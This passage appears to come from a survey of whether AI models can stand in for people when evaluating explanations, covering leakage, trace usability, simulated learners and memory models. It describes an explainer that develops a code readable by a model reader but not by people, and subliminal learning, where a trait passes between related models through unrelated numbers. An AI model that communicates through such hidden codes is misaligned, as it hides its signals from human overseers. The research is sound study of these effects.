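Even among models, a trace that helps one may not help another. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models of different sizes the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the same 1,000 correct solutions and had them finish the rest. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached the right answer in 71.0% of attempts, while a 4-billion-parameter model did so in 91.9%. For the solutions that were hardest for the smallest model to continue, the figures were 48.0% and 84.8%.

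Part of this difference has nothing to do with the traces, because a larger model would also solve more of the problems without help. The measure doesn't include a baseline score without help, so it gives an accuracy level rather than a proxy gain. Still, the solutions were identical and all correct, so correctness alone doesn't make a text usable for a particular reader.

The models that solve problems best don't necessarily write the traces that are most usable to weaker models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 traces from 12 models and gave progressively longer portions of them to two weak models. They used only problems that all 12 writers had solved, and scored each writer's usability as the weak models' average accuracy across all the portions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate writer but ranked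 11th out of 12 for usability. Overall, accuracy and usability had a correlation of −0.39.

The four models with the longest traces ranked highest, which suggests that the traces that help weak models most may be the kind that Bhambri and colleagues' participants found most tiring. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed similar after a statistical adjustment for it. The ranking also hardly depended on which of the two weak models read the traces (rank correlation 0.90). The score is therefore a dependable guide to what helps other weak models, for instance when one has to monitor a stronger model, but not necessarily to what helps people.

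Sharing a trace can also lead models to agree on a wrong answer. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) removed any explicit statement of the answer from traces, then passed them between five models answering questions about medical calculations. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, including agreement on some wrong answers. The weakest model's accuracy rose from 10% without a trace to 34% with one from a stronger model, but a trace from the weakest model cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 45% to 24%.

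Pal and colleagues also had 15 computer science and healthcare researchers rate traces from four sources. The sources that produced more agreement between models received higher ratings. Four sources are too few to establish a correlation, as the paper acknowledges, so this result doesn't show that agreement can stand in for human judgement. The researchers also rated the traces without using them to solve anything, because many lacked the medical knowledge to do so. A trace that is easy to follow but leads readers to the wrong answer could produce both high agreement and high ratings.

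## What can a model get from an explanation that a person cannot?

A model can sometimes read the answer off an explanation that tells a person nothing. Suppose a film-review classifier highlights a tenth of the words in each review. For a positive verdict it highlights the first tenth, and for a negative verdict the next tenth. Take this invented review of 20 words:

> The opening drags, but the two leads are wonderful together and the last half hour made everyone around me cry.

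The explanation highlights "The opening" when the verdict is positive and "drags, but" when it is negative. A reading agent that trains on such examples will learn that a highlight at the very start means "positive" and predict every verdict correctly. Someone who doesn't know the code will look for meaning in "The opening" and find none. In a review that begins "A truly wonderful film", the highlight for a negative verdict would be "wonderful film", which would suggest to that person that the verdict was positive.

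This is an extreme case of label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer without conveying the reasons for it. If the agent's accuracy rises from 90% to 100% while people's stays at 70%, the proxy gain is 10 points and the human gain is zero. People who get feedback after each answer might work out the code. They would then also score 100% without knowing why the classifier reached its verdicts, so testing people doesn't rule out leakage.

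### An explainer that developed its own code

Such a code can arise without anyone designing it. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained an explainer together with a model reader, and on one task the explainer's messages came to suit the reader far better than they suited people. The explainer picks a few words from a text, and the reader uses them, ignoring their order, to predict the output of a separate, fixed classifier. The reader is a simple linear model because a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations.

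Training minimises

$$L = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid m) + \lambda\,\lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert^2,$$

where $m$ is the set of chosen words and $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's output. The first term rewards the pair for getting that output across. The second makes the explainer predict the classifier's internal state $h$, which should tie its choice of words to how the classifier decided.

Because the explainer receives the classifier's output, it could learn to use arbitrary words to signal each answer. To guard against this, Treviso and Martins banned 127 very common words, such as "the", and by the end of training they gave the explainer the classifier's output only 20% of the time.

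They then had two people per task predict the classifier's output on 200 texts from the chosen words. One task used film reviews. The other used pairs of sentences, where the classifier judges whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For the pairs, both the people and the model also saw the whole second sentence. These are the shares of correct predictions:

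| How the words were chosen | Film reviews: model | Film reviews: people | Sentence pairs: model | Sentence pairs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient | 84.5% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 65.8% |
| By the classifier's attention | 93.0% | 89.3% | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| By the explainer trained with the reader | 98.5% | 96.8% | 93.5% | 58.0% |

On film reviews, the trained explainer worked best for both the model and people. On sentence pairs, it did 17 points better than attention for the model but 14 points worse for people. People were unsure about 65% of its messages, compared with 25% for attention.

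In one pair, the second sentence was "The woman is riding a horse." The explainer chose "cow", "horse", "fence" and "inside", although "woman" and "riding" were available. The model reader still correctly predicted that the classifier's label was support. A person can't tell from those four words that a woman is riding a horse.

Treviso and Martins looked for trivial codes by measuring how varied the explainer's words were. On film reviews, the word choices of an explainer that never saw the classifier's output had an entropy of 6.16, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 70 words. Entropy fell to 3.72, or about 13 words, for an explainer that always saw the output. The model reader's success was 93.0% with the first explainer and 99.9% with the second.

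However, low word variety doesn't show whether people can follow the code. The film-review explainer already had a small vocabulary in the version that people tested, but it included words that people understand, like "great" and "bad". On sentence pairs, letting the explainer see the output 20% of the time left word variety unchanged and raised the model's success from 80.7% to 93.4%. People could make little use of that version, but a check of word variety would not have flagged it.

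### What the remedies leave open

Pruthi and colleagues remove the explanation before the test, so a student can't read the answer from it. As a control, they tried the first-words code on their students. After training on 1,000 reviews without explanations, BERT-base agreed with the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews. When it was also trained on the code, through attention regularisation, agreement fell to 82.8%. Training with the code had pushed its attention towards the start of each review, whatever was written there.

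With the code, BERT-large lost only 2.3 points under the same training. The BiLSTM without attention, trained on 4,000 reviews with multitask learning, gained 6.3 points, more than it gained from LIME and three of the other six real methods. Random highlights had already given it 4.7 points, so most of that gain didn't come from the code. With 8,000 reviews, the code did worse than random highlights. A worthless explanation could therefore appear useful in a study that compared explanations only with no explanation, so such a study needs both random highlights and a trivial code as controls.

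Hiding the explanations for the test cases also makes the test less like ordinary use, and it doesn't stop every kind of leakage. In Poché and colleagues' tests, the mock method that revealed the meaning of "Class_0" ranked first even though readers saw no explanations for those cases.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, instead keep the explanation available and adjust the score. For each case $i$, let $d_i$ be the change in the reader's correctness when it gets the explanation as well as the input: +1, 0 or −1. Let $k_i = 1$ if the reader can predict the teacher's output from the explanation alone, and $k_i = 0$ if it can't. The score averages the change within each group and then gives both groups equal weight:

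$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0} d_i + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1} d_i\right)$$

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak. On those 90 cases, the reader is right 72 times without the explanation and 90 times with it, a gain of 20 points. On the other 10, the reader is right 8 times without it and 6 times with it, a loss of 20 points. The ordinary gain across all 100 cases is 16 points, but the adjusted score is 0.

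Those 10 cases count for half the score, and in practice the group can be even smaller. Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions and 97% for sentence pairs. With the first-words code, every explanation leaks, so the score is undefined, as Pruthi and colleagues point out. If a single explanation failed to leak, and the reader got 80% of the other cases right without help, the score would be −40, 10 or 60 depending on that one case.

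The leakage label is also imperfect. A reader guessing among three answers will be right a third of the time, so about a third of explanations with no content would count as leaking.

Hase and colleagues checked the method by having three members of their team act as readers on 600 cases. The people and the model student agreed on whether an explanation leaked in 78% of them, but they agreed less about which explanations helped. In 159 cases, the explanation turned the model student's wrong prediction into a right one. It did the same for the person in only 50 of those cases and made no difference to the person in 104, often because they could already predict the output from the input. The team balanced the sample across the model student's results, so these shares don't describe a typical set of explanations. Even after adjusting for leakage, then, a gain for the model student doesn't establish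 a gain for people. Asking people for ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because crowdworkers rated leaking explanations slightly higher.

Another safeguard is to allow only explanations in a form that people can read, such as highlighted words. This rules out giving the student all of the teacher's weights, which would make the student a perfect simulator. But it still allows messages that people may be able to read but not use, such as the first-words code, which consists of highlighted words, and the messages from Treviso and Martins' explainer, which used ordinary English words.

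Pruthi and colleagues also vary the students, so that an explanation can't score well by suiting just one. That helps when the students react differently, as BERT-base and the BiLSTM did to the code. It wouldn't help with reading agents that have the explanation during the test, because all of them could learn the code and their agreement would look like confirmation.

### Rationales that give away the answer in plain words

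Some explanations leak the answer to people too. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) studied two collections of crowd-written rationales for multiple-choice commonsense questions, CoS-E and the more carefully written ECQA. For a question about where to find a cheap book, a CoS-E writer wrote "discount shop retail shop", which points to the right option, "discount store", without explaining why it is right.

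One of the authors sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by whether they gave away the answer and whether they added background knowledge. A T5-base model that had trained on CoS-E rationales then answered the questions with the rationales in view:

| Type of rationale | Number | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives away the answer, no background | 547 | 96.3% |
| Gives away the answer, adds background | 82 | 97.6% |
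| Adds background only | 59 | 71.2% |
| Neither | 533 | 58.0% |

Overall the model scored 78.5%, compared with 57.0% for a model that neither trained on rationales nor saw them. If the questions in the four groups were equally hard, about 95% of that improvement came from rationales that revealed the answer.

Sun and colleagues emphasise that background knowledge helps even without leakage. They report a 47% relative improvement, from 40.7% to 59.9% on 59 questions, after training with only 5% of the rationales. But the 40.7% comes from a model that had never trained with rationales, and adding them to its input had cut its accuracy on the whole set from 57.0% to 46.1%. Much of the improvement is probably recovery from that drop. QuaRTz, a set of questions with general facts that don't reveal the answer, provides better evidence. Accuracy rose from 70.9% to 81.5% when those facts were included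 in training and testing.

ECQA contained a less obvious shortcut, because its rationales always explain the correct option first. A model trained on the rationales in their original order scored 97.8%, but only 76.3% when the researchers shuffled the sentences. A model trained on shuffled rationales scored 96.6% on shuffled ones, so the sentences contained enough information to answer the questions even when out of order. The first model had learned to rely on the sentences' position, whereas a person could probably have used them in either order.

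Sun and colleagues report that people found additional information in 93% of ECQA rationales and 12% of CoS-E ones, but the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Its abstract implies 88% and 7%, a direct test with raters gave 86% and 30%, and the 12% matches the author's hand-sorting. ECQA's percentage is much higher in every version. All of these figures are based on judgements about what the rationales contain, and nobody measured whether the rationales made people more accurate.

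People could exploit the leaks. Given only the rationale and the answer options, they picked the right answer for 78% of ECQA questions and 43% of CoS-E questions. A leak in plain words can therefore raise both the proxy gain and the human gain. The two would then agree, but both would overstate how much the rationale explains.

### Traces from the wrong maze

A trained student can benefit from a trace unrelated to the problem it accompanies. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Each trace lists the squares that A\* considered, with each square's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal.

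Researchers trained three models on 500,000 mazes and tested them on new mazes of the same type. The first was trained on only the correct paths, and it found a valid path 10.0% of the time. The second was also given the A\* traces, which record the search through each maze, and it found a valid path 79.9% of the time. For the third, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so that each correct path came with a record of the search through some other maze. That model found a valid path 83.3% of the time.

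Models trained with swapped traces did even better in a second experiment, where the training mazes were more open. On another type of open maze, the model trained with swapped traces solved 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for the model trained with correct traces. At test time, each model wrote its own trace before answering, and none of the traces from the swapped-trace models was valid for the maze being solved.

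Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. When they swapped a small share of the traces in a smaller dataset, accuracy fell, but it recovered as swapped traces came to make up most of the data. Perhaps writing a familiar kind of sequence gives the model more computation before it commits to a path. Nobody tested people with these traces, but a person solving a maze would presumably gain nothing from a list of squares in a different maze.

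Swapping explanations between examples exposes the problem. The correct traces produced a gain of about 70 points by the usual measure, but a loss of 3.4 points compared with swapped traces. Choosing a student unlike the teacher wouldn't have prevented the problem, because the teacher was a search algorithm and the students were neural networks.

### Signals that pass between related models

Subliminal learning does depend on the similarity between student and teacher. In experiments summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained on the numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. They found that this happens when the student and teacher share a base model, meaning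 that both started from the same trained weights.

They saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small Qwen model. Researchers still disagree about how general it is. As its title suggests, the later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of added weights. Even if that is right, the effect could matter for any evaluation that trains its students with LoRA.

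The subliminal learning experiments used numbers rather than explanations, so they don't show that the effect has inflated any gain measured with model students. But a teacher also generates its rationales, and a student with the same base model might pick up some of the teacher's tendencies from them. It could then predict the teacher better without using anything a person could find in the words. If a gain appears in a related student but disappears in one from another model family, there is little reason to expect it in people.

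Pruthi and colleagues' BERT-base student had the same design as its teacher. But attention highlights also helped the BiLSTM student more than random highlights did, and the BiLSTM shares no weights with BERT, so a shared base model can't fully explain the advantage of attention highlights.

Similarity can also affect a reader's accuracy in more ordinary ways. In Hase and colleagues' check, people were better at predicting human answers and the model at predicting model outputs, with an average difference of about 13 points. A reader that resembles the teacher may therefore seem to understand an explanation when it would have given the same answer without it.

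### What people see and models miss

The opposite error can occur when people understand part of an explanation that the model student misses. The model's low score then makes a useful explanation look useless. This is most likely with visual explanations, because current models still misread pictures that people find easy.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text. A model that misreads a picture may therefore not correct itself with more time to think.

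Models fail in similar ways on other recent image tests. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of horses pulling ploughs and asks whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that they were slack. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

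None of these tests used explanations, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a wrong answer would be surprising, so the results don't show how often a model would misread a heat map. They do suggest checking whether a model can read one before relying on its score. Suppose a heat map shows that a skin-cancer classifier responded to a ruler at the edge of the photograph instead of the mole. A person might see the problem at once, while a model that misplaces the bright area would gain nothing from the map. Asking the model which object the bright area covers would reveal the error. If it answers wrongly, its low proxy gain is not evidence against the heat map.

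Researchers can give a model student the numbers behind a plot instead of the plot itself, as in Chen and colleagues' data-bug task. This avoids perception errors, but it can't test whether a person will spot the answer in the plot.

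## How do limits of memory and attention change what people get from an explanation?

Unlike most stand-ins, people forget explanations and skip parts of them. Pruthi and colleagues' model students trained on up to 8,000 reviews, and training usually goes through the same examples several times. The participants in Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim's *CoAX* (2026) saw ten examples once, then predicted the teacher's output on new cases.

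The simulated participant from that work is also called CoAX. It is a set of short formulas, with no language model, for how someone recalls past examples and uses an explanation. Its task is forward simulation with two possible labels, such as predicting whether a classifier will call a wine Type 1 or Type 2 given its acidity, alcohol content and three other features.

### A memory that fades

To label a new case $x$, CoAX compares it with each remembered example $x'$:

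$$S(x, x') = e^{-\alpha\, d(x,x') + A}, \qquad A = -\lambda \ln(\Delta t)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two cases, $\alpha$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $\Delta t$ is the time since the person saw the example. The activation $A$ falls as the example ages, at a rate $\lambda$ that CoAX sets to 0.5 for everyone. If $A$ is below a threshold $\rho$, the simulated person can't retrieve the example at all. The probability of each label is its share of the total similarity:

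$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{x':\,y'=y} S(x,x')}{\sum_{x'} S(x,x')}$$

Since $e^{-0.5\ln \Delta t} = 1/\sqrt{\Delta t}$, an example from ten steps ago has $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ times the weight of an equally similar example from one step ago.

Older memories fade, and this can change a person's answer. Suppose someone classifies a new wine by comparing it with two they remember. The first, a Type 1, has a similarity of 0.6 to the new wine, and the second, a Type 2, has a similarity of 0.2. If both memories were equally fresh, the person would answer "Type 1" 75% of the time. If the first memory is ten steps old and the second only one, the first memory's weight drops from 0.6 to 0.19, and the person would answer "Type 1" only 49% of the time.

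The threshold may matter less than this fading. The average fitted values of $\rho$ are around −2.5, which corresponds to losing an example after about 150 steps. If a step is one trial, that is longer than a whole session. But the individual values are hard to trust, because the reported standard deviations are larger than the paper's search range for $\rho$ allows.

### What people did with the scores

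Bin Rawshan and colleagues first had 20 undergraduates think aloud while they made predictions. Some of the explanations were signed attributions, which show how strongly each feature pushes towards either label. Others were importance scores, which leave out the direction. The students used them in several ways:

- **Attending to a few features.** Some decided that, say, vinegar taint mattered and ignored the rest. Students without explanations did this, and some who had explanations gave up on them and did the same.
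- **Following the largest scores.** Others looked at the features with the highest scores for the case at hand, then recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- **Adding up the attributions.** With signed attributions, this only required comparing the bars on each side. With importance scores, the students had to remember which label each feature favoured.
- **Reading importance scores as feature values.** One student reasoned that if vinegar taint was more important than alcohol, the wine was Type 1. This ignores how much of either the wine contained.

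CoAX has a version of each strategy, plus random answering. For adding up importance scores, the rule is

$$P(y=1) = \sigma\Big(\zeta \sum_r a_r^+ y_r\Big),$$

where $a_r^+$ is a feature's score, $y_r$ is +1 or −1 depending on the label the person thinks it favours, and $\zeta$ sets how strongly the total affects the answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Suppose alcohol scores 0.6 and favours the first label, while sulphates (0.3) and pH (0.2) favour the second. The total is 0.1, and with $\zeta = 2.8$, the average fitted value, the person picks the first label 57% of the time. If they misremember the direction for alcohol, the total becomes −1.1 and the figure drops to 4%.

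The main study had 335 online participants, after 165 others were excluded for failing comprehension questions. Each participant worked with one of three datasets (wine quality, personal income or forest type) and saw attributions, importance scores or no explanation. After ten training examples, those with explanations predicted 18 cases with the explanation in view and 18 without it, then repeated the procedure in a second session. The table gives the accuracy of the group that saw no explanation and, below it, the gain in each condition over that group.

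| | Income: people | Income: CoAX | Forest: people | Forest: CoAX | Wine: people | Wine: CoAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw explanations | 68.4% | 60.5% | 58.0% | 55.8% | 61.3% | 64.8% |
| Attributions in view | +17.4 | +18.4 | +36.7 | +40.6 | +22.5 | +16.1 |
| Attributions removed | +11.3 | +12.9 | −1.4 | +0.4 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Importance scores in view | +11.7 | +16.9 | +3.7 | +8.8 | +4.1 | +1.0 |
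| Importance scores removed | +5.3 | +8.8 | +0.6 | +1.7 | +7.8 | +4.0 |

In the forest data, attributions raised accuracy by 37 points while people could see them but did not raise it once they were removed, so people may retain little. Signed attributions nearly reveal the teacher's output, so people could add up the bars without learning how the teacher treats each feature. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend of lasting learning from explanations, but in their appendix only one of the six comparisons with explanations removed is statistically significant.

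The fitted strategies may explain why importance scores helped less. When people saw these scores, 37% to 39% of sessions best matched adding up, 22% to 35% matched ignoring the explanation, and only 3% to 7% matched mistaking the scores for feature values. Explanations also can't do much for people who aren't trying, and random answering was the best fit for 14.2% of participants.

### Is CoAX a better stand-in?

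Bin Rawshan and colleagues trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a small neural network on the same ten examples as each participant. These models resemble the agents in Chen and colleagues' SimEvals, but with a human-sized training set. They still didn't behave like people. On the income data without explanations, the network and the nearest-neighbour model were more accurate than people. With attributions, all three models were less accurate than people, perhaps because ten examples are too few for them to learn that adding up the scores works. A developer using them as stand-ins would have underestimated how much attributions help.

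CoAX also predicted individual answers better by one measure. The prediction error below is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the participant's actual answer. Lower is better, and a model that always gave each of two answers a 50% chance would score 0.69.

| | No explanation | Importance scores | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, best ordinary model | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
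| Prediction error, CoAX | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| BIC, best ordinary model | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.3 |
| BIC, CoAX | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.7 |

With attributions, an error of 0.31 means that CoAX typically gave the participant's answer a probability of about 73%, compared with 65% for the neural network. But CoAX can choose among strategies and adjust its settings to the same 18 answers on which it is then scored. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises this kind of flexibility:

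$$\text{BIC} = 2nL + p\ln n$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $n = 18$ is the number of answers, and $p$ is the number of settings fitted to them. The published scores imply about two settings for the network and five for CoAX. With attributions, the network scores 15.5 + 5.8 = 21.3 and CoAX scores roughly 11.2 + 14.5 = 25.7. The network's lower score means it fits better than CoAX, although the paper's table marks CoAX as the best fit. CoAX's advantage in the other two conditions is about one point.

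The paper also reports a correlation of 0.988 between CoAX's group accuracies and people's. The correlation is about 0.95 across the three datasets when calculated from the group averages in the paper's appendix. That is still high, but CoAX's accuracies were 3 to 8 points below people's in every income condition, where people may have drawn on what they already knew about earnings.

The gains in the table are a more useful test. CoAX misses the human gain by 3.2 points on average, while a rule that predicts no effect would miss by 10.7. The simulation uses strategy frequencies and settings fitted to the same participants, so this small error is not a forecast error. The match does show that a few simple strategies can account for the results. It was somewhat harder to achieve because the distributions of settings were the same for all three datasets.

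To forecast the gain from a new explanation, one would need to know which strategies people will adopt, and CoAX can't predict them without new human data. One could test how much this matters by fitting the strategy frequencies on two datasets and predicting the gains on the third. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using CoAX to form hypotheses and then testing them with people.

### Explanations that people can read but not remember

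A companion study, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), compared two ways of explaining a teacher's overall behaviour. One was a small decision tree of rules, such as checking whether a wine's alcohol is above 11% and then looking at its vinegar taint. The other was a list of weights to multiply by the features and add up. Each explanation agreed with the teacher in 90% of cases, so a model that followed either one exactly would score 90%, and the two would look equally good.

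The 340 participants did better with rules in some conditions and with weights in others. With the rules in view, people predicted the teacher correctly 78.7% of the time on mushroom data and 74.8% on wine data, but both figures fell to 63.9% when they had to rely on memory. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the explanation in view. Rules therefore did better than weights on the mushroom data when the explanation was visible (78.7% against 65.6%), but worse on the wine data when people worked from memory (63.9% against 72.3%). Every participant saw an explanation, so the study can't show how much better people do with one than without.

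The simulated participant in this study, CoXAM, stores an explanation in pieces, such as one threshold or one weight. The activation of a piece is

$$A = \ln\Big(\sum_j \Delta t_j^{-0.5}\Big) - m + \varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta t_j$ is the time since each past use, $m$ counts mismatches with what the person is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Leaving out the noise, a matching piece used once, ten steps ago, has an activation of −1.15. If the person also used it five and two steps ago, the activation is 0.39, so practice makes it easier to retrieve.

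Rules are hard to remember partly because using them takes several recalls. Following a decision tree through two levels takes seven: the feature, threshold and branch at each level, then the label at the end. If each recall succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole path would succeed only 48% of the time. Someone who remembers just the signs of the two or three largest weights in a linear model can still make a decent guess.

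CoXAM also accounts for effort. It values a strategy $s$ as

$$V(s) = U(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[T(s)],$$

where $U$ is the probability of a correct answer, $T$ is the time taken and $\gamma$ is the cost of time. When simulated participants had seen both kinds of explanation for the wine data, they tended to use the rules, which took 9.1 seconds, over a slightly more accurate strategy using weights, which took 11.1. If a second costs as much as one percentage point of accuracy, saving two seconds is worth giving up nearly two points.

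Across 12 conditions, CoXAM's forward-simulation accuracies had a correlation of 0.91 with people's and a typical error of 1.8 points. On the harder task of changing one feature to flip the teacher's output, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. As with CoAX, CoXAM's settings were fitted to the same participants. The participants were also a selected group, since another 300 people had failed the comprehension questions.

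### Seeing more of a model and noticing less

People don't have to remember an explanation that stays on the screen, but it can draw their attention away from the case itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first two, the model used either two or eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and model predictions.

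A computer can use visible coefficients to calculate a model's prediction exactly, whether there are two or eight. People predicted the model's price best when they saw two coefficients and worst when they saw eight. But even with two, their own estimates of ordinary apartments' prices were no more accurate than those of people who couldn't see the coefficients.

The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. This difference appeared again in the second experiment, which used lower prices, but not in the third, where people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model.

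In the fourth experiment, the effect came back, but a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms largely removed it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. That is plausible, but a warning that points out the problem would probably help regardless of why people missed it. Scoring a stand-in only on forward simulation would capture the benefit of two visible coefficients but not the uncorrected errors.

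Overload can also slow people down without making them less accurate. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of rules about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge couldn't help them. Each extra line of rules added about one second to people's answer times, and each newly defined concept added about six. People also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out in full than when they named it and referred back to it, a difference that wouldn't show up in a simple word count.

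None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only the 367 of 900 recruits who met criteria such as passing the practice questions. Careful participants can make up for a complicated explanation by taking longer. Someone in a hurry might skip part of it and get the answer wrong, so a stand-in that matches careful participants may not match people in ordinary use.

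### Would a smaller model or a shorter context do?

Choosing a smaller language model doesn't seem to reproduce these limits. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, ranging from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.4. People could repeat about 7 digits in order on average, while every model could repeat 20. The models were close to perfect on the other tests too, regardless of size, and telling them to imitate a person with limited memory usually made little difference.

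*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people in memory tests see one item at a time and have to hold it in mind, while researchers typically put all the items in the model's context. The model can therefore look back at earlier items.

Shortening the context removes some of that advantage, but crudely. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) limited models to between 12 and 120 of the 188 trials in a learning task. Most models became less accurate, but the goals they chose hardly changed and remained unlike people's. A model with a short context loses everything outside it and keeps the rest intact, whereas in CoAX an old example fades gradually and can still be recalled when it closely matches the present case.

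Wang and colleagues had more success when they made models summarise what they read in at most four notes and answer from the notes alone. Four is a common estimate of how many items adults can hold in mind. The models' scores moved closer to people's, especially on tests of short-term memory, but the models still made different mistakes. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 94% for models using notes. A stand-in could therefore forget as much of an explanation as people do but lose different parts of it, so tests that use it could favour the wrong explanation.

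Their last experiment came close to testing this. A hundred people each read one of 40 texts (ten fictional biographies in four versions) and answered questions from memory. The best simulator, Llama 3 8B with four notes, picked the text that people remembered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Other models didn't improve as consistently. The human ranking was also noisy, because each text had an average of only 2.5 readers and 25 answers. If people get 70% right, the difference between two texts has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

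Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, similarly limited how many statements from a text a language model could keep when answering reading tests for Norwegian schoolchildren. Without the limit, six models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader got at least 95% of the questions right, while pupils got 69%. The limit brought the simulated scores closer to the pupils'. This doesn't show that limited memory caused the pupils' errors, since a child may also fail a question because of an unfamiliar word.

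Some language models make errors that look like human memory failures. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models on the N-back task, which asks whether each letter in a sequence matches the one N places earlier. The models' performance fell as N grew, as people's does. When N was two, the models wrongly reported a match for 79% of letters that had appeared one or three places earlier, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

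The models hadn't lost any letters, because the whole sequence was still in their context. A simple classifier using their internal activity identified 95% of these false matches as false. When Gong blurred the identity of the competing letters inside the models, performance improved in 42 of 43 comparisons. The models could find the right letter, but the other letters interfered with their use of it. *Unable to Forget* (2025) also attributes retrieval failures in language models to interference, and suggests that a longer context window won't by itself fix them.

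Interference may also cause many human errors on this task, so the resemblance between people and the model could be more than superficial. But the two would still differ if people had to wait before using an explanation. A model prone to interference might confuse the thresholds in a decision tree with many similar branches, as a person might, but an hour's delay would not affect the model if the tree stayed in its context. Testing both people and the model right after they read an explanation could therefore produce a match that disappears by the time people need to use the explanation.

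## Can a language model play someone who knows less than it does?

An explanation can only help someone who lacks what it provides. Suppose a pupil adds ½ and ¼ and gets 2/6 by adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. A good explanation would lead this pupil to ¾. A language model told to play the pupil can also write "2/6", but it can already do the sum correctly. If it writes "¾" after being given an explanation, the explanation may not have caused the change.

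Models often fail to act ignorant even before they receive an explanation. In Balog and Bakken's reading tests, models playing fifth-graders got almost everything right, and the more capable models resembled the pupils less. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores more closely than any leading model did.

### The competence paradox

Developers train a language model to be broadly capable, then ask it to behave like a learner with partial knowledge. In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this problem the competence paradox. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert knowledge still shapes its answers when it plays a novice. Its mistakes may then be superficial changes to a correct solution instead of the results of a consistent misunderstanding.

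They want every simulation to specify which concepts, strategies and resources the learner can use at each moment, what causes the learner's errors, and how this changes with teaching. They grade specifications on five levels:

- **E0:** nothing is specified, as when a prompt just asks for a fifth-grader.
- **E1:** the learner has a fixed set of knowledge or errors.
- **E2:** that set changes with the learner's place in a curriculum.
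- **E3:** explicit misconceptions cause the errors.
- **E4:** the learner's knowledge, and the way it changes, are fitted to records of real people.

An E3 specification for the pupil above would include the pupil's error of adding numerators and denominators separately. The simulated pupil should then give 2/5 as the answer to ½ + ⅓, repeat that answer when the question is reworded, and still do other sums as well as a pupil of that level would. Yuan and colleagues ran no experiments, and a model may not follow a specification just because it is in the prompt. But with a specification, researchers can check whether the model has followed it.

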